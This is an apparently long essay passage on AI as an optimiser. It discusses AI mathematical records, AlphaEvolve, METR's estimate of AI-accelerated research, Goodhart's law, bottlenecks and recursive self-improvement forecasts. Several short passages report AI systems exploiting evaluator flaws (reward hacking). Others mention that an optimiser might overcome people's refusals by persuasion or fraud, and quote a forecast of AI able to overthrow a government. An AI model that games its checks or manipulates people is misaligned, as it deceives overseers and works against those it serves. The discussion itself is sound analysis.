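It is less clear how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. The Riemann hypothesis was still an open Millennium problem in September, so OpenAI's agents presumably tried it then and didn't find a proof. This suggests that the guidance helped, although the two companies' models also differ. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used.

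### A broken assumption and a record-breaking search

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps. People had found slightly faster methods, but for three decades researchers assumed that none could bring the exponent below 2, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproves the assumption with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. It also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

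The new method saves hardly any work. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and any extra overhead could easily cancel that out. The list would need about 10^376 numbers before the lower exponent halved the number of steps. The AI system found a lower exponent than people ever had, but its method may be no faster on a real computer.

AI has also broken records for elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found one with a rank of at least 28, and the record didn't reach 29 until 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell posted curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 less than four days apart (Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, *curve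 #273* and *curve #302*). Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used an unreleased version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, but that both have extensive knowledge of the field.

Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes the race that followed. Searchers using AI found thousands more curves of rank at least 30 or 31. Samuel Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves. Three of them have rank at least 32. Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li found one of the three, and *Rank ≥ 32* lists it with its 32 starting points.

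Finding a rank-32 curve scores about 61 bits compared with picking one of those 10^19 curves at random. But the searchers used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which takes slices of a particular surface to produce curves much more likely to have a high rank. Since August, Li has found several other surfaces that work well. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, sees no hint that any person or computer has a method for reaching ever higher ranks.

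### AlphaEvolve and its successors

In engineering, people can often write a program that scores a design even when they don't know how to improve it. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes advantage of this. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and scores it.
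2. AlphaEvolve chooses some good programs from its store and puts them into a language model's input.
3. The language model proposes changes.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the store if it is promising.
5. The cycle returns to step 2.

This resembles natural selection among the finches, except that a language model generates the variants. The model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes are much more likely to help than random mutations.

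AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. Like Strassen's method, AlphaEvolve's works on larger grids too. AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

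Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that expert advice in the instructions usually led to better results. They also had to watch for solutions that exploited flaws in the evaluator.

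Later systems need fewer attempts. ShinkaEvolve (2025), from Sakana AI, found a new best arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing 150 programs, where earlier systems had needed thousands. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) continues to train a model's weights on the one problem the model is trying to solve. For a few hundred dollars per problem, its method produced code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier entries in a programming competition.

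### Contests against the clock

The Japanese company AtCoder runs programming contests that come close to a fair comparison between AI and people. All entrants get the same optimisation problem, with no known best answer, and the same time to write a program for it.

In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in AtCoder's ten-hour world final in Tokyo against 12 of the best human contestants. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won with a score about 9.5% above the model's, but the model beat the other 11. That December, an agent from Sakana AI came first in a four-hour AtCoder contest with more than 800 human entrants. The problem was to plan a simulated production line in which some machines make others. The agent's model use cost about $1,300, or $325 an hour, which is more than most programmers earn but not extraordinary for a first-place result.

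These comparisons leave out some of each side's resources. The $1,300 doesn't include the cost of pretraining the models, but it would also be odd to count Dębiak's years of practice as part of a single contest. The agent could also explore many solutions in parallel, while each person worked alone.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has looked at whether AI helps a leading company build better AI. It compares the progress of researchers who use AI heavily with the company's earlier progress, so this isn't a comparison of AI with people.

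According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. That score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

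The estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to these tests than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

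METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the speed-up. Its tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

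software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles. Tadepalli doesn't dispute that progress has sped up, but estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing power is counted.

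AI's role in AI research is growing quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users increased their daily coding-agent use from about $1,000 per person at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $1.75 million per researcher.

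People still do the most important parts of training an AI model. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to these parts. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw signs this could change soon.

### Where people still lead

AI can beat people at robotics tasks that are narrow and that a simulator can reproduce. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called Swift mostly in simulation and raced it against three human champions. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. But the human pilots coped better with accidents, which makes them the stronger optimisers by Flint's test of recovery from disturbance. They could carry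 on after a crash if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not been trained to recover.

Housework involves more variety. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks for a simulated robot and gave entrants 10,000 demonstrations by people controlling the robot remotely. The winning system scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. The people and the AI systems used the same robot body, so its hands and motors can't explain why the AI systems did worse.

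Epoch AI's trial of leading models on its own work suggested that people also keep an advantage in jobs where they have to learn as they go. The training methods behind the mathematical results are hard to apply to such jobs, because an office has no equivalent of a proof checker. A manager may need months to tell whether a new employee has good judgement.

Another human strength is choosing which problems are worth solving. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". The elliptic-curve records fit Ord's view, since AI took a method from 2006 much further but hasn't produced a new idea about whether ranks are limited. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research, where companies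 mainly want methods that train better models and don't need a deep theory of why the methods work.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In optimisation terms, they object to how outcomes are ranked. The 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis rank very high if the measure is theorems proved, but if it is how much mathematicians understand, most of the value will come later, when someone explains the proof. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but it may take decades to find out whether a question was fruitful, so there is no quick score for fruitfulness to train a model on.

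### More code, but not as many more products

Large gains in coding activity have led to much smaller gains in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

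Both figures could be true if, for example, writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what users complain about. A rise of 180% makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, so it now takes 13% of the original release time. The other 64% hasn't changed, so a release takes 77% as long as before, and the team can make 30% more of them. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could make only 56% more releases.

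The figures could also have other causes. Some of the additional code may have gone into larger releases, or into internal tools that companies never publish. But if AI had made the whole process 2.8 times as productive, releases and downloads should have risen by much more.

### Better search or just more of it?

Much of the progress on the elliptic curves came from searching more. Roughly one in three billion billion of the curves had a rank of at least 32. A computer testing a billion curves a second would need about 100 years to find one, while a thousand such computers would need less than six weeks. Li's new surfaces would improve the search itself if they produced more high-rank curves for the same number of tests.

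The AtCoder win is stronger evidence of efficiency, since the agent had a modest budget and the same four hours as everyone else. ShinkaEvolve's 150 tests also show AI search becoming more efficient, but only compared with other AI systems.

The Navier–Stokes result is harder to judge. If 100 mathematicians had each spent five working years on the problem since the 1930s, they would have worked about a million hours, slightly more than the agents' 880,000. By that rough measure, the agents were at least as efficient as people. But they started with everything those mathematicians had published, and perhaps with a useful rumour. The comparison would also look different if measured in money or energy. For the Riemann hypothesis, even this rough calculation is impossible without a figure for the computing power.

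Greater resources still make a system better at steering events. OpenAI could start 10,000 agents within days, but it couldn't have hired 10,000 experts on the Navier–Stokes equations, because there aren't that many. Extra agents help most when a problem allows many separate attempts and a computer can identify a good one. They would help much less with a software product that a team has to release before it can see whether anyone uses it.

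## What could stop AI from out-optimising people everywhere?

AI's clearest wins so far are in fields where a computer can quickly check the result. Its lead may not spread to everything people do, for four main reasons: most goals have no reliable score, most work leaves no record to learn from, some problems are too hard for any computer, and many projects depend on things that thinking can't speed up. All four limit people too, so they preserve people's lead only where they limit AI more.

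### Scores that stop working

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody starts aiming for it. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 scheduling programs for a delivery firm, and an automatic test scores each one. The score is the program's true quality plus random noise. Both follow bell curves with the same spread, a standard deviation of 1 point. For a program that scores 4 points above average:

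expected quality = score × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance) = 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

The firm should expect this program to be only 2 points better than average, because half of its high score is probably luck. Testing more programs still helps, though. The highest-scoring of 1,000 programs would typically score 4.6 and be 2.3 points better than average, and the highest-scoring of a million would typically score 6.9 and be 3.4 points better.

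Now suppose one of the 1,000 programs exploits a bug in the test that adds 10 points to its score. That program will almost certainly come first. But the bug has nothing to do with quality, so the firm should expect the winner to be no better than average, which means the search has gained it nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Noise is heavy-tailed if huge errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. If the noise has much heavier tails than true quality, then as the required score rises, the expected quality of the options that pass eventually returns to the average. If the noise has light enough tails and is independent of quality, expected quality keeps rising as long as better options exist. The result can also be worse than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses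 a case in which a very high score is a bad sign because the largest errors tend to occur in the worst options.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human judges. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But the researchers doubt that errors in the scores are independent of the answers' quality, and they think future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

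An optimiser with an accurate model of the errors in its score can correct for them. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every measurement is exactly 10 points too high or too low. A score of 11 could mean a quality of 1 or 21, but 21 is practically impossible, so the true quality is almost certainly 1. *Embedded Agency* also describes a more cautious method, which is to pick at random from the top 1% of options instead of taking the highest. With this method, the delivery firm would pick from its ten highest-scoring programs, only one of which exploits the bug, and could expect a gain of about 1.7 points.

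Corrections of this kind are least reliable when the search reaches options unlike any the designers tested. A stronger optimiser reaches such options more often, so it is more likely to find the bug. People also pursue bad measures, as when a school teaches to the test, but they have one advantage when the goal is to please people. They can judge the result directly, as a diner judges a meal, while an AI system needs their feedback, which may take years for a large decision.

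### Work that nobody records

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems could master AI research inside a data centre and still be unable to teach themselves most other jobs. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of the steps. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, even if a system learned a thousand times more from each example, because there are no examples of the work to learn from.

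Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Their designers would need to know what success looks like in jobs they don't yet understand. Even in programming, automatic graders are unreliable. On a test called SWE-bench, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist yet. For example, customers don't know whether they'll pay for a new dish until they see it on a menu.

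AI companies already fill some of these gaps by paying experts for practice material. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how data firms divide the economy into very narrow jobs, such as buying a foreign company with borrowed money, and build a simulated workplace for each. The leading AI companies buy thousands of these simulations, but each one covers only a small part of the economy.

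The research organisation Forethought responds to the wider objection in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It agrees that today's methods would need far too much data, but expects automated AI researchers to invent a method that learns from as little data as a person does. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text but also worked for images, sound and robot control. Researchers could develop a new method on mathematics and programming, then check that it also works on an online game or a government's computer system. The method would then need only a modest amount of data from each job. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience.

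Forethought expects some delays. AI systems learned today's research methods from millions of explanations and programs written by humans, but any technique they invent will have no such examples at first. Once they surpass the best experts, they will also have to create better training data rather than collect it. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of a rapid burst of AI progress.

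This is a good answer for work that people could record but haven't, but a weaker one for work whose results take years to appear. Four months of recordings from 1,000 restaurants would show how the owners order food and plan shifts, but few of the restaurants would close in that time, so the recordings would contain little evidence of which decisions keep a restaurant open. Human owners have the same difficulty, and each sees only a few restaurants in a career. An AI system could follow thousands for ten years and learn from all of them. Missing data is therefore more likely to delay AI in such jobs than to keep people ahead permanently.

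### Hard and unpredictable problems

Some problems appear to be too hard for any computer, however clever its program. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an opinion piece on an investor's blog, argues that debates about AI should start there. One of its examples is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, which is an NP-complete problem. A proposed answer to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Pebblebed concludes that AI systems face such problems everywhere, just as people do.

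The best-known method that guarantees the shortest route through n stops takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, 20 stops take less than half a second, but 60 stops take about 130,000 years. That method has to work on every possible map, and particular maps can be much easier. In 2006, researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. A delivery firm also doesn't need the very shortest route, and ordinary programs usually come within a few per cent of it.

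Hardness results therefore rule out an optimiser that always finds the best answer, if the assumptions behind them are true. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack an efficient method, and experts have been wrong about hardness before, as with the refuted 3SUM hypothesis, although that result saved hardly any work. Hardness doesn't prevent AI from beating people, because people face the same limits and can't find the best route through 60 stops in their heads either. In practice, hardness is mainly useful for defence, because an AI system can't break well-designed encryption just by thinking harder, although it might find a mistake in the software or trick someone into revealing a password.

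Unpredictability also limits every optimiser. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately allows about ten more doublings before the forecast becomes useless, which adds about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. People can be just as hard to predict. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, but the plans become worthless within minutes because the other players do something unexpected. Reed expects that if an AI system improved itself in isolation, its plans would fail in much the same way in the outside world.

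Even when nobody can predict far ahead, whoever notices changes early and responds well has an advantage. A firm that recalculates its routes every minute, for example, doesn't need to know next week's traffic. Current AI systems may be worse than people at adapting over long projects, but that is a weakness in how they learn, and unpredictability itself is no reason to expect it to last.

### Experiments, energy and consent

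Someone who could plan a restaurant in a second would still have to wait for the builders. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of them compared smart AI systems to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution. Horsepower mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived.

AI research has bottlenecks of its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour for the steps AI can't do, data, and computing power for three purposes: training models, running them and testing new ideas. How much a shortage of computing power for experiments would matter depends on whether more thinking can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a simple model in which research labour L and experiment computing C matter equally at the start:

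research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose L and C both start at 1, and a company then uses AI to raise L to 100. If σ is 2, output rises about 30-fold, because good researchers can learn a lot from a few small experiments. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, however much more labour the company adds.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its main estimate, labour and computing were strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate even if computing were scarce. The paper adds that computing could still be a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments with models as large as the leading ones. The data come from years when AI did little of the research, so they can't show what would happen after a hundredfold rise in labour.

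Tasks that only people can do could cause a similar problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. Making AI more efficient increases the amount of automated work, but the share of tasks that still need a person falls only when AI becomes more capable.

Energy could limit growth sooner. In Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a July 2025 interview, Patel noted that fourfold annual growth can't last. Five years at that rate is a thousandfold increase. He expected the largest training runs to exhaust the available energy by 2030 at the latest. Slower hardware growth would slow progress but wouldn't stop it at the human level, because developers can also get more from the machines they have.

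People can also refuse to cooperate. Forethought considers this a more serious obstacle than a shortage of data, since companies may withhold records that could help their competitors. It suggests that an AI company could pay a very high price for the records, or train a separate model that only the company supplying them may use. It also recognises that managers may not trust such a deal, employees may resist being replaced and the law may protect customers' data. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid burst of AI progress, because firms that refused to cooperate would lose to those that agreed.

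This argument is weaker where there is little competition. A court or a planning office doesn't lose customers by working slowly. Consent also differs from the other bottlenecks because people can withhold it on purpose, for example by pausing the development of more powerful systems. A better optimiser might get around some refusals by persuasion or fraud, so the protection consent gives depends partly on the system's goals.

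### Could AI research spread the lead?

Many researchers think AI will overcome these limits by improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". AI improving AI is more generally called recursive self-improvement.

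Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the central question is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Suppose each improvement to an AI system led to k more of the same size. Starting from one improvement, the total would approach 2 if k were 0.5. If k were 1.5, the tenth round of further improvements alone would bring about 58.

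The speed of growth also depends on delays. The first reactor had k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a few neutrons appeared late. Without them, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. For AI, the equivalent difference is between rewriting software, which can take hours, and waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky sets out arguments for both low and high returns on self-improvement. The argument for low returns is that many searches need exponentially more work for each equal gain. If gains grow with the logarithm of the work done, a million units of work return about 20 units. Adding those 20 to the next million raises the next return by only 0.00003, so self-improvement would stall. Against this, Yudkowsky argues that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to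 *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified, and it is only indirect evidence about AI, since engineers may face different obstacles from natural selection.

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a present k of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that useful ideas get harder to find and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though he wrote in September 2026, before METR's assessment found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding weakens his last point, but a one-off doubling doesn't show that k is above 1, especially while companies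 are also buying more computing power.

Patel made the case for rapid self-improvement on 13 November 2026, having earlier expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. The argument has six steps:

1. AI is already speeding up research at the leading AI companies.
2. Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve once a computer can check its answers. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem.
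3. AI research is also largely checkable, and it rewards persistence and combining known ideas. The researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did, from ideas already available.
4. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
5. Automated research will then fit many years of progress into one.
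6. The improvements will apply to every field, so AI will be at least as good as the best human experts at everything by 2030.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but the argument requires only that AI become very good at AI research. It could then produce as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

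Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing a measure that AI can't game, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. Patel's main answer is that researchers can use several measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. A real advance should improve many scores at once, because good learning methods tend to be general. For instance, reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many other fields.

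Wu also argued that progress depends on data, which people have to supply. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in other fields, so Patel expects AI to automate this work too.

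Using many measures is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law, but at least one of Patel's measures has already proved limited. By late 2026, the leading models were mastering unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, yet none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Checking is also slower than it is in mathematics.

The last step, from AI research to every other field, has the least evidence behind it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress mostly doubt that this automation will carry over to other work, so METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds.

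Tadepalli also thinks the present speed-up is smaller than it looks. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff said AI made them 12 times as fast. But Tadepalli calculates that if AI made every researcher even 7 times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

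### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, from "top-expert-dominating AI", which could do all white-collar work. He puts the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at a bit less than 50%.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects present weaknesses, such as the need for so much data, to disappear quickly after that.

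Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the same event about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better software can sustain rapid progress while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. But he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

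In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train and run large models. He thinks it could automate much of pretraining research in two to three years. This would make experiments easier and AI much cheaper to use, but Lambert doesn't expect it to change the nature of the models dramatically. He thinks they may not become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and programming.

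At the other extreme, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows development, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Most of these people accept that AI can greatly speed up AI research. They disagree mainly about how long this can continue on limited computing power and whether the gains will carry over to work that is hard to check. The most useful evidence on the second question would be results outside mathematics and programming. Lambert's forecast would look too cautious if a model trained mostly on checkable tasks could learn an ordinary office job as quickly as a new employee. If models still needed thousands of specially built practice tasks to learn such jobs in 2029, Patel's would look too bold.

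Past forecasts are a reason for caution in both directions. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then achieved. But Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show at most that AI will advance more slowly and unevenly than Kokotajlo or Patel expects, and don't cast doubt on the direction of progress.

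## Is optimisation a sound basis for calling a system intelligent?

Even a correct forecast of everything AI will do wouldn't settle whether AI will be intelligent, because that depends on how intelligence is defined. Yudkowsky defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means getting good results from limited resources in many fields. This ties intelligence to optimisation more closely than most definitions do. The definition would be too wide if it covered things that plainly aren't intelligent, and too narrow if it left out things that are.

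### Optimisers that few people would call intelligent

Natural selection has breadth, since it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, but it is extremely inefficient. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky argues that human engineers would far surpass biology if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10^44 experiments. But efficiency comes in degrees, so a process that is stupid by Yudkowsky's standard could still have some intelligence.

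Exhaustive search fails for the same reason. A program that tries every option can handle any problem that comes with a list of options and a way to score them, but it would have needed 77 years to plan one van's deliveries. It does very well on small problems. A laptop can run through all 255,168 games of Tic-Tac-Toe in less than a second and then never lose. A program that does this is efficient but too narrow to count as intelligent, because it can't do anything else.

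A ball settling in a bowl also shows why breadth is needed. If the bowl's surface has a million equal spots and the ball stops at the lowest, the result scores 20 bits. The ball needs no fuel or computer, so requiring efficiency only makes it look better. But it can only roll downhill, so requiring breadth excludes it. Both requirements are needed because each excludes cases that the other allows.

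### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is harder to exclude. In his thought experiment, a team writes down every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies always make sense. The list would be enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the second line. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth.

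The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of those games would not be evidence that the copier is brilliant.

Requiring breadth doesn't rule out the machine, since an hour's conversation can cover any subject. Block also argues that the same method could control a robot, because its sensors can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. Requiring efficiency does rule it out in practice. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters of fairly ordinary English could type about 10^367 different messages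 at each turn. Over 50 turns, the table would need more than 10^17,000 entries. The observable universe contains only about 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists normally consider meaningful.

Block anticipated this problem and imagined a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. There the machine might be small and fast. We could still call it inefficient by counting the programmers' work against it, but then we would also have to count training against an AI system and evolution against a person. Block's complaint is that the machine never works anything out, not that it is inefficient.

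McDermott, a computer scientist, isn't sure that the machine lacks intelligence. He imagines that researchers one day write a program that models a human mind, and that another program automatically converts it into a table with the same replies, so no programmer has thought of the puns in advance. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, we can't simply dismiss the table, which is just a faster version of it. This removes Block's point about who deserves the credit, but it doesn't show that thinking survives the conversion, since a printed multiplication table gives the same answers as a calculator without multiplying.

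Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), that the machine's use of language shows its lack of intelligence, and that its inner workings don't matter. If so, a definition based on results could exclude the machine if it covered the right results. But Block can reply that the programmers could add whatever behaviour was missing.

Today's AI systems don't work like Block's machine. A few trillion parameters can't store a reply to every possible conversation, so a language model has to compute most of its replies. Block's example shows that a system could in principle produce good results without thought, but it leaves open how much thought there is in a system that computes its replies.

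### Wealth and power

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Suppose a billionaire and a shopkeeper both want their village to have a railway station. The billionaire pays for one, while the shopkeeper writes letters for ten years without success. The billionaire has steered events much further but may not be any more intelligent.

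Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes the same objection to his own earlier definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. By that standard, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together, and much less from clever planning.

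Yudkowsky answers that intelligence is about how well a system uses its resources, so the billionaire's money counts as a cost. One reader adds that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that engineers designed.

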